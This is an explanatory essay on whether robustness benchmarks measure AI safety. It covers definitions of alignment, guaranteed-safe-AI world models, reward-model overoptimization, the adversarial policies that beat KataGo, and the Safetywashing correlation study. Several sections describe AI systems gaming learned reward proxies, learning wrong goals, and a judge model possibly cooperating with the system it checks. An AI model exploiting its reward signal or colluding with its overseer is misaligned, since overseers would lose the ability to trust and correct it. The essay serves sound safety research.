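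The FDA's reports may be incomplete, and they aren't meant to determine causes. Tests on archived X-rays can't detect injuries to patients. The lack of a confirmed injury is therefore weak evidence that these models are harmless. But without one, medicine offers weaker support than driving for the claim that incompetence under distribution shift is already hurting people.

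## The reply that no alignment guarantee holds without capability robustness

Another reply to the critics concerns what a developer can promise, and it does not depend on showing that incompetence has already hurt anyone. An alignment guarantee is a justified claim, proved or statistical, that a system will behave acceptably in a stated range of situations. Defenders argue that if that range includes conditions unlike the training data, the system has to stay competent in those conditions, because a good goal is little help to a system that misreads its situation. This argument can be read as a point about what "alignment" means or as a practical warning that systems with good goals can still blunder.

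### Competing definitions of alignment

Evan Hubinger, who coined "objective robustness", published a set of definitions in 2020 that fit the first reading. An agent is impact aligned if it takes no actions that people would judge to be bad, dangerous or catastrophic. It is intent aligned if perfect pursuit of the goal it appears to have would be impact aligned. It is capability robust if it pursues that apparent goal well even on unfamiliar data. He connected the three with an implication:

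intent alignment + capability robustness ⇒ impact alignment

Hubinger noted that solving the parts of impact alignment solves the whole problem, but solving the whole does not necessarily solve each part. For example, an agent that freezes harmlessly whenever it meets something new takes no bad actions, so it is impact aligned without being capability robust. Under his definitions, capability robustness is part of one route to good behaviour, so a defender who thinks every route requires it has to argue for that separately.

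Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had drawn the boundary elsewhere in 2018. He called an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, and compared it to a human assistant who is trying her hardest. She may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, and still be aligned herself. More knowledge would make her a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. By his 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he was calling this property "intent alignment". The choice of definition can change the risk estimates people quote. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said his 10% estimate covered only AI that isn't trying to do what its builders want, and left out most of what people normally worry about.

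The essay *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* defines alignment much more broadly, as doing the right thing even outside the training distribution.

Suppose a system is trying to help a patient but misreads an unfamiliar kind of scan and recommends the wrong drug. It is aligned by Christiano's definition, intent aligned but not impact aligned by Hubinger's, and not aligned by the essay's. People using different definitions could still agree on what the system did and how badly it hurt the patient. Much of the dispute over whether robustness benchmarks measure alignment is about which definition to use.

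The remaining disagreement is about priorities. Christiano at first preferred his narrow definition partly because broader ones include problems that he thought were much less urgent. In the discussion that followed, he conceded that a definition is a bad way to decide which research comes first. Wei Dai worried in the same discussion that the narrow definition would influence priorities anyway, by moving urgent problems into the "competence" category, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs. Rohin Shah defended the split with a prediction that doesn't depend on how "alignment" is defined. He thought that an AI trying to do what people want could certainly make mistakes but was much less likely to cause human extinction.

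### A wrong goal reached by mistake

The practical version of the reply depends on a case in which a well-meaning system does great harm. One critic of Christiano's definition described an AI that learns what its user wants by watching her, using built-in assumptions about how people's behaviour reflects their wishes. If those assumptions are wrong, the AI may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it with all its skill, while arguably still trying to do what she wants.

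This failure starts with a bad inference, though from the outside it looks like goal misgeneralization. It shows how an unreliable agent can end up optimizing the wrong thing, which Hendrycks's remark didn't explain. Like the Cruise crash, it also weakens the severity claim, because only part of the system fails.

The case is still a thought experiment. Shah thought a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until it understood people's values better. Dai doubted that an AI could tell which actions are high-impact without already knowing a lot about those values.

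### What a guarantee contains

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what a guarantee would require. It is a position paper, and many of its examples are proposals. In its framework, a safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. Distribution shift can undermine each part, for example in a driverless car.

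| Part | Example | How a shift can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians | A trained network decides what counts as a pedestrian, and it fails on an unusual one |
| World model | A description of roads, weather and other drivers | Other drivers change their habits |
| Verifier | A proof that the car obeys the rule in the model, or a bound based on tests | The proof remains valid for a model that no longer fits the road; the tests no longer resemble real driving |

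Engineers can write some specifications entirely by hand, but others need a trained network to match their terms to objects in the world. In Tempe, Uber's software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, so a rule about pedestrians would not have protected her. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can often specify safety for a whole car even when they cannot define correct object detection. A rule for the whole car is easier to write, but the car still has to perceive what is in front of it.

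Dalrymple and colleagues use road tests to illustrate how a world model can fail. If a driverless car travels a million miles without needing help from its test driver, one may infer a low failure rate under the same conditions. But people who get used to driverless cars may start driving more aggressively around them, and the inference might then no longer hold. They advise developers to assume that distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

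World models of complicated settings are hard to write by hand, so one proposal is to have language models write them. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, tried this with five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each language model wrote three formal models of each of nine simple games. Of the 135 formal models, 134 passed a strict check for whether they ran and were internally consistent, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' own model of the game. The main error was adding structure that the researchers' model did not have. Llama 3.3, the oldest of the five language models, had the most exact matches, with nine, while Claude Opus 5 had one.

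Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since there can be several reasonable ways to divide a game into states. The study also did not test distribution shift. Still, a flawless proof about any of the other 106 working models would have applied to something different from the reference game. Accurate prediction would not be enough either, according to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

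Mathematical proofs remain valid when conditions change, but they cover less than people may assume. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) credits Smith (1985) with the point that a proof relates a system to a model of it, but never relates that model to the world. For example, one might prove that an AI agent records only payments within its budget, but the service it paid could still have charged additional fees. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, says that worst-case guarantees are hard to obtain partly because they require assumptions about the environment.

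Dalrymple and colleagues do not require the AI to be competent, though. In their scheme, the verifier must approve any output before it takes effect, so an AI that proposes nonsense in unfamiliar conditions does no harm if the verifier rejects it. The world model must be robust instead, as must whatever tells the system what situation it is in. Some narrow guarantees hardly depend on the situation. The examples they give include guarantees that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials and that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens.

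The reply is therefore too strong if read literally. A guarantee can hold without a broadly competent AI, but if it covers behaviour in an open and changing environment, some part of the system has to handle the changes correctly. Researchers do not yet know how to build that part for general use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but describes verifiable world models as still hard to build. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

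### How small error rates add up

A guarantee also has to hold over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If a system is provably safe in that model, it should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, a bound that shrinks as n grows.

The same arithmetic applies to a system's decisions. As an original illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious error in each decision, independently of the others. Its chance of making at least one in 10,000 decisions is

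1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

To reduce that chance to 1%, developers would have to lower the error rate to about one in a million.

Now suppose that 1% of the decisions arise in unfamiliar conditions, where the system makes a serious error once in every 100 decisions. The chance of at least one serious error rises to about 86%. The 100 unfamiliar decisions produce one error on average, about as many as the other 9,900. A developer who measured only familiar decisions would miss about half the expected errors.

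The result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If the errors in the original example came in bursts of ten at the same overall rate, the chance of any error would be only about 10%, but each failure would be much larger. Distribution shift could well cause such bursts, because an unfamiliar condition such as fog can last for many decisions. The calculation also counts errors regardless of their cause, so it is as much an argument for objective robustness as for capability robustness.

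Commercial aviation shows that very low failure rates are possible. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights, but notes that deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall roughly a hundredfold. It argues that AI developers will have much less time and many more kinds of failure to track. Developers can also reduce the number of decisions a guarantee has to cover. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

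### Necessary, but not sufficient

Even when a guarantee needs capability robustness, it needs other things too. A system that competently pursues a wrong goal violates the guarantee, and if the direction claim is right, making it more competent could increase the danger. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a system that recognises features unique to the test environment and behaves well only there. Skill at telling familiar conditions from unfamiliar ones might help it do this.

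Showing that capability robustness is necessary also doesn't settle where the next unit of effort should go. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a good outcome requires both a right goal, with probability g, and lasting competence, with probability c. If these are independent, the chance of a good outcome is gc, which is 45% when g is 50% and c is 90%. Raising c by ten percentage points would increase that chance to 50%, while raising g by the same amount would increase it to 54%. If the starting values were swapped, raising c would bring the larger gain, even though both conditions are equally necessary in either case.

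Which investment is better also depends on what each improvement costs and whether somebody would make it anyway. Companies have a commercial reason to make their products reliable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* says there is some truth in the idea that safety will improve as customers come to need it, but predicts that markets and institutions will adapt too slowly. A defender of the benchmarks would need evidence that they will also adapt too slowly to provide capability robustness in particular.

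### Systems that stop when unsure

A developer might try to avoid the need for broad competence by building a system that stops or asks a person for help whenever it is unsure. This approach has some theoretical support. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent that can consult a mentor but may also make irreparable mistakes. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either consults the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

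They also found a large exception. If the mentor's behaviour is of a kind that an agent could learn when mistakes are recoverable, an algorithm exists that asks the mentor less and less often and still has regret approaching zero, where regret is how far a learner falls short of the standard set for it. The objection depends on this result, because it means the agent doesn't have to master every situation in advance.

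An agent that can ask for help must know when to ask. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends earlier work on such agents to cases where they must be effective as well as avoid catastrophe. Unlike the earlier methods it discusses, its method relies on a measure of similarity between states. If that measure is poor, the agent may treat a flooded road as much like a wet one and drive on without asking. Noticing an unfamiliar situation is therefore a capability that must itself remain reliable under distribution shift.

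Current out-of-distribution detectors do this unevenly. Developers often tune a detector on examples of unfamiliar images and test it on other images from the same collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, suspected that such detectors learn to recognise the collection, much as the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues learned to recognise hospitals. They compared the usual test with one on a collection the detector had never seen. The table gives average AUROC for an untuned score and for the largest linear detector they tuned. CIFAR-100 is a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

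| Familiar images | Detector | Usual test | Unseen collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Untuned | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| ImageNet | Tuned | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Untuned | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tuned | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, about three quarters of the apparent gain from tuning disappeared on a new collection. On CIFAR-100, the tuned detector did worse than the untuned score. Not every published result has this flaw. Lee and Kang found no such inflation when they tuned a single number on a separate validation collection, as is common.

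Performance also depends on how closely the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) includes results for ReAct, an established detector, applied to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ReAct's AUROC was about 95% for photographs from iNaturalist but about 73% for SSB-hard, whose categories closely resemble ImageNet's. With a smaller network, the SSB-hard figure was about 62%.

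Language models have a related problem with questions that they cannot answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on questions that had unknown answers, lacked necessary information or rested on false premises, among other defects. Larger models were little better at declining to answer, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but still fail to decline the unsolvable ones.

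Those results are for models from 2025 or earlier, and training may reduce the weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the improvement named in its title. Its tests pair answerable school-level mathematics questions with unanswerable ones, so a model cannot do well just by refusing everything.

The evidence only partly answers the objection. A system that stops when unsure needs far less competence than one that must cope with every situation, so some benchmarks are more relevant than others. Tests of out-of-distribution detection measure an ability such a system needs. ImageNet-C measures how accurately a system labels damaged photographs, which this system could instead pass to a person.

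Stopping can be dangerous too. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use would be unsafe. They propose monitors that check the world model's assumptions as the car drives, and a backup system that takes over if those assumptions fail. The backup would have a more limited safety specification and assume less about its surroundings. But it would still have to work in the conditions where the main system's assumptions failed, for example by finding the side of the road so the car can pull over.

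## The reply that reward models and other learned judges must be robust

Developers often train one AI system on scores from another, which serves as a learned proxy for human judgement. If the scoring model misjudges unfamiliar material, the system trained on its scores may become very good at the wrong thing. A capability failure in one model then gives another model a wrong goal, so this reply connects the two kinds of robustness that critics separate.

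### How a misjudgement becomes a goal

The most common learned proxy is a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, because people can't read every answer a chatbot produces in training. The argument goes as follows:

1. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to predict which answer people prefer.
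2. Developers train the main system to produce answers that score highly.
3. This training reinforces whatever raises the score, including features that the reward model overrates.
4. As the main system changes, its answers become less like the ones people compared, and the reward model's scores become less accurate.
5. The main system ends up skilled at producing answers that the reward model overrates.

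Searching for high scores also makes rare errors common. As an original illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than any good answer. On a random sample, the reward model is right about 99.9% of answers. If a program generates 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a bad one is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

With 5,000 answers, the chance is about 99.3%.

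In his Alignment Newsletter comment, Hendrycks wrote that adversarial robustness is "needed for proxy gaming", because models that encode proxies have to withstand optimizers. He adds in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that if cheating the proxy becomes hard enough, the optimizer may have to pursue the real objective. He also claims that an agent made unreliable by novel events could start optimizing the wrong thing. The argument about proxies suggests how this could happen, since a novel event could cause errors in the learned proxy that the agent uses to choose between plans.

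FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, developed the argument further in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It observed that most plans for aligning a powerful "main" system rely on "helper" systems to train or check it. FAR.AI subjectively rated the risk that the main system exploits the helper as high when the helper's score is the training signal, as in RLHF, and low to medium when the helper only audits the main system. The main system can exploit the helper without intending to, because an ordinary training algorithm can find the helper's weak points.

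FAR.AI also answers the severity claim. It agrees that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe directly through incompetence alone, but its main worry is that an incompetent helper system will produce a capable main system with the wrong goal.

The direction claim assumes that more competence leaves the goal unchanged, but a more robust reward model should make a wrong goal less likely in the system it trains. It would also let developers train that system harder and make it more capable, which could still be dangerous if some chance of a wrong goal remained.

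### How the true score rises and falls

To measure this effect, researchers need to know how good each answer really is, and paying people to judge enough answers would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of them.

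They then optimized a language model's answers against the proxies in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, here the optimized answers from the original ones. With d as its square root, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

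- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α determines the initial gain and β the later decline. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The corresponding ratio for reinforcement learning is about 7.4. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

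Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the decline. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, so selecting for the proxy still improves quality. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to distribution shift. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

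The experiment supports the early steps of the argument better than the last step. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model, so the model can't acquire a new goal that way. Reinforcement learning does change it, but the experiment measured only the quality of its answers, not whether it would pursue the proxy's errors in new situations. The measured harm was only a lower score from another reward model.

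The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. It used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Reward models for language are still imperfect on ordinary inputs, so their failures under optimization might only show that they aren't yet good enough. Go provides a harder test, because its best programs are far stronger than any human. One of these, KataGo, combines a search through possible moves with a learned judge, a network that estimates KataGo's chance of winning from any position.

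In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it is already superhuman. At 10 million steps, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

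The adversary was generally bad at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games.

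KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others by training adversaries against each defended program. All the results in the table are for 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-written examples of the attack | 56% |
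| Nine rounds of finding a new attack and training against it | 42% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, a different design | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games against 512 search steps but only 4% against 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found it easy to defend against an attack that doesn't adapt. After training on the hand-written examples, KataGo never lost to the original adversary. It would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made up of that adversary's games, even though a new adversary could still beat it.

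These results strongly support the claim that a search can find serious errors in a very capable network. They don't show that such errors give another system a wrong goal, since the adversary was rewarded for winning and learned to win. Go programs may also be unusually vulnerable. Wang and colleagues raise the possibility that their result is specific to Go, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a likely cause is that the programs learn mostly by playing against themselves.

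### Making reward models more robust

One defence against errors of this kind is to find them before the main system does. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes training a language model to write answers that one reward model scores highly but others score differently. The resulting answers are poor and unlike the reward model's training data. The paper also found that a reward model's uncertainty does not reliably indicate the quality of answers like those in its training data. This may limit another common defence, which is to penalise answers the model is unsure about.

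*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested whether adversarially trained reward models produce better chatbots. A language model acting as judge preferred the chatbots trained with these reward models to those trained with the ordinary one, and the preferred chatbots also drifted less from the original model. The reward model with the strongest adversarial training did worse than the ordinary one on a standard held-out test but produced better chatbots. This is good evidence that a static test can miss a kind of robustness that matters, although a language model is a fallible judge.

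*HARVE* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness of reward models. The pairs cover 13 types of exploit, and eight reward models failed badly on some types. The paper also edited the last part of the reward model to make it less sensitive to features associated with the exploits, which improved robustness without further training. But the pairs are fixed, and the Go results suggest that success against known exploits may not carry over to new ones.

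More human comparisons would also help, but perhaps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also analysed a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. They proved that, in this model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

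σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the highest gold score each proxy could achieve rose at about the predicted rate. For the smallest proxy, a slightly different formula fit about as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a chatbot. Their limit applies however well developers use the comparisons, so part of the problem is missing information, which better training of the reward model can't supply.

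### Alternatives to a robust judge

Proponents of this reply argue that learned proxies must be robust, but developers could instead optimize against them less. They can stop training before the true score falls, or periodically collect new human comparisons and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same total distance d among k reward models would add βd log k to the final score, assuming that the coefficients α and β stay constant and that the distances are additive.

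FAR.AI is more interested in methods that work even with vulnerable helpers than in making the helpers robust. It put the chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world at 20%, and noted that many researchers had already tried, with modest success. Among other things, it suggests regularly resetting the main system to an earlier version and continuing its training with the latest helper. The helper would then only need to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick.

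A judge can also make mistakes that do little damage. In one of FAR.AI's examples, a driverless car earns 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 10 for crashing, but the reward model wrongly gives it 3 points for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker could use the stickers to waste a passenger's time, but not to make crashing worthwhile. For safety, a judge mainly needs to avoid giving high scores to disastrous behaviour. This is still hard, because the disastrous cases may be the ones that people have never scored.

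### Which benchmarks the argument supports

The argument best supports tests that optimize against a judge and check its scores against human judgement or a better model, as Gao and colleagues did. Among the benchmarks of 2016 to 2022, RobustBench comes closest to this, since its automated attacks search for each classifier's mistakes. ImageNet-A is less closely related because it tests every later network on the same fixed set of photographs, chosen because one network misclassified them.

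ImageNet-C and the tumour dataset in WILDS measure average performance on images with fog or blur, or on slides from another hospital, without searching for inputs that cause errors. That average can be excellent even if an optimizer could easily find the remaining errors.

Hendrycks offers two reasons to think such work is still relevant to judges. In the newsletter, he calls reliability in rare events "a simpler problem on the way to adversarial robustness". Researchers may solve the problems in that order, but this doesn't show that a method that helps with fog will help a reward model. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, he explains that researchers often study images because the strongest known attacks work there, so images give a better idea of what defending against a powerful optimizer would involve. This second reason supports RobustBench more than ImageNet-C.

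Transfer between these problems is doubtful. *Pragmatic AI Safety* acknowledges the criticism that little knowledge seems to pass between work on images and work on text. FAR.AI also cites research in which making image models more robust to one type of attack made them less robust to another.

A test of a reward model can be useful without running an optimizer, though. If training tends to make answers longer, researchers can give the reward model unusually long answers and see whether it overrates them. This would be an ordinary distribution-shift benchmark, applied to a judge and to a shift that optimization is likely to cause. The argument therefore supports more shift benchmarks for reward models, but it gives little reason to count a tumour detector's score at a new hospital as evidence about reward models.

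### What a perfect judge would leave unsolved

Hendrycks writes in *Pragmatic AI Safety* that a fully robust model of human values "should be safe to optimize". Goal misgeneralization is a reason to doubt this. Even if a reward model scored every answer in training correctly, the trained system could learn a different goal that earned the same scores, as the CoinRun agent did.

Whether this objection applies depends on how developers use the judge. If the judge only provides rewards during training, the system may later pursue a goal that the judge would have rejected. If the system also consults the judge whenever it chooses a plan, the judge can reject bad plans in new situations too. Hendrycks's claim is more convincing in the second case, although the system must still describe its plans and their consequences accurately to the judge.

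The judge could also have the wrong target. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes reward what merely looks right, as when a robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would repeat their mistake. *Pragmatic AI Safety* also lists the objection that if the judge is a capable agent with its own goals, it might cooperate with the system it is supposed to check.

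Still, a robust judge could help prevent goal misgeneralization. Koch and colleagues made it rarer in CoinRun by varying the coin's position in a small share of training levels. That was easy because the game's code gave the correct reward wherever the coin was. For a chatbot, more varied training means more situations unlike those people have judged, and it will teach the right goal only if the reward model scores them correctly.

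## Do robustness scores measure anything beyond general capability?

According to the scale claim, capability failures disappear as models grow. If that is true, all three replies matter less, and robustness scores should rise with general capability whether or not anyone works on robustness.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks, ran the most extensive test of this in *Safetywashing*. They asked whether common safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from general capability. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting a gain in general capability as progress on safety.

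### Building a capability score

For language models, Ren and colleagues gave each model a single capability score in four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests, which included school mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
2. They rescaled each test to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because its scores were more spread out.
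3. They found the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most, known as the first principal component.
4. They added up each model's rescaled scores using those weights.

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a large open model. For image classifiers, the equivalent number was accuracy on ImageNet.

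They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. For n models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's two ranks. A value of 100% means that the two orders are identical, −100% means that one is the reverse of the other, and a value near zero means that they are unrelated. Where necessary, Ren and colleagues reversed a benchmark's scores so that higher always meant safer.

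They call a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, their capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. The 40% cut-off is a convention, and 26 models are too few to apply it precisely. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% across 26 independent models has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 68%. Many of the models come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

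### Fixed tests and searching attacks

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Accuracy on unaltered photographs that an earlier network misclassified | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Judging whether one text follows from another, on items selected to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Language tasks with typos, paraphrases and other alterations | 65.5% |
| AdvGLUE++ | Similar tasks with stronger alterations | 45.8% |
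| Gradient-based attacks on ImageNet | Accuracy on images with small changes calculated to cause errors | −41.8% |
| Calibration on ImageNet, by RMS error | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 15.2% |
| Calibration on ImageNet, by Brier score | Confidence and accuracy combined | 98.5% |

The ImageNet-A result is the most damaging to the benchmarks. ImageNet-A, which Hendrycks helped to build, ranks classifiers in almost the same order as ordinary accuracy does, though Ren and colleagues allow that it may have captured something distinct in earlier models. AdvGLUE does little better. The ordinary language tasks it is based on correlated with capability at 61.7%, so altering the text did nothing to separate the benchmark from capability.

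Gradient-based attacks gave the opposite result, and so did jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety training. Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak correlated with general capability at between −28.4% and −42.8%. Ren and colleagues suggest that fixed tests are more likely to track capability than attacks that search for errors. The superhuman Go programs that lost to newly trained adversaries fit this pattern.

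However, the −41.8% correlation is little evidence about scale, because it comes from classifiers that developers had trained on attacked images. Many were copies of the same few designs, trained against attacks of different strengths. Stronger training of this kind usually makes a classifier harder to fool and less accurate on ordinary images, which could produce a negative correlation even if larger classifiers were more robust. The correlation does show that accuracy on ordinary images is a poor substitute for a test under attack.

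The study also does not address much of the original dispute. It tested image robustness only with ImageNet-A and gradient-based attacks, so it has no results for the fog and blur of ImageNet-C or the new hospitals in WILDS. A system that stops when unsure depends on anomaly detection, which includes out-of-distribution detection, but Ren and colleagues left it out because they thought it lacked well-established benchmarks.

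### Why two measures of calibration disagree

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, predictions made with 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Root mean square (RMS) calibration error measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. Lower values are better for both.

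For the model's top answer, let c be its confidence and p the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. The Brier score then splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (c − p)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part of the Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as p approaches 100%, so an accurate model gets a good score almost regardless of its calibration.

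Three invented models show the effect.

| Confidence | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.04 | 0.049 |

The last model is the only one that overstates its confidence, yet it has the best Brier score. This explains how calibration in vision can correlate with accuracy at 98.5% by one measure and 15.2% by the other. Ren and colleagues found a similar gap in language models, at 95.5% and 20.1%. They accept that the Brier score can be useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, because accuracy then changes little. Whether "calibration" improves with scale therefore depends on which formula is used, and readers of a headline score may never notice that choice.

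### How to read a high or low correlation

A low correlation with general capability does not show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that assigned scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, a larger comparison of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that benchmarks said to measure the same safety property often ranked models quite differently. Either some of them measure something else, or a word such as "bias" covers several unrelated things.

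Correlations can also depend heavily on the sample. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. The share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with a standard knowledge test on the first nine models, but 0.16 on twenty. On those twenty, a measure that also gave credit for catching unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71. The work is a preprint and the models date from 2024 and 2025, but it is a good reason to distrust any single correlation from a small group of models.

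A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the *Safetywashing* team's summary of its findings for the alignment community, objected that high correlations reflect how AI has developed so far and are weak evidence about the benchmarks themselves. The reader argued that more capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have applied more safety research to them. A co-author of the paper largely agreed, saying that a correlation depends on which models and capability tests one chooses and doesn't establish a causal link, but still considered it a practical starting point for finding out which problems will persist as models grow.

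This objection matters because the scale claim is that failures will shrink without special safety work. If developers adopt a robustness technique in all their best models, robustness will start to correlate with capability, and the research that produced the technique will look unnecessary. The post even calls this correlation the ideal outcome, arguing for training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. The objection is weaker against the ImageNet-A result, because most of the classifiers in that comparison came from general-purpose training.

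*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) defines safety benchmarks by whether they assess a model's potential to cause harm. By that standard, a test could correlate perfectly with general capability and still measure safety. A high correlation is evidence about whether a problem needs its own research programme, but not about whether the problem is hurting anyone now. For example, a hospital using today's tumour detector does not benefit from the accuracy of a future one.

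### Hendrycks against both sides

Hendrycks, one of the best-known defenders of robustness research, contributed the idea for this paper, made the major decisions about framing and wrote the summaries of arguments for and against each research area. The paper is at most a partial reversal for him, because *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had already said that safety researchers should choose problems that greater capability will not solve. The new paper supplied evidence that some existing benchmarks, including one of his own, do not meet that criterion.

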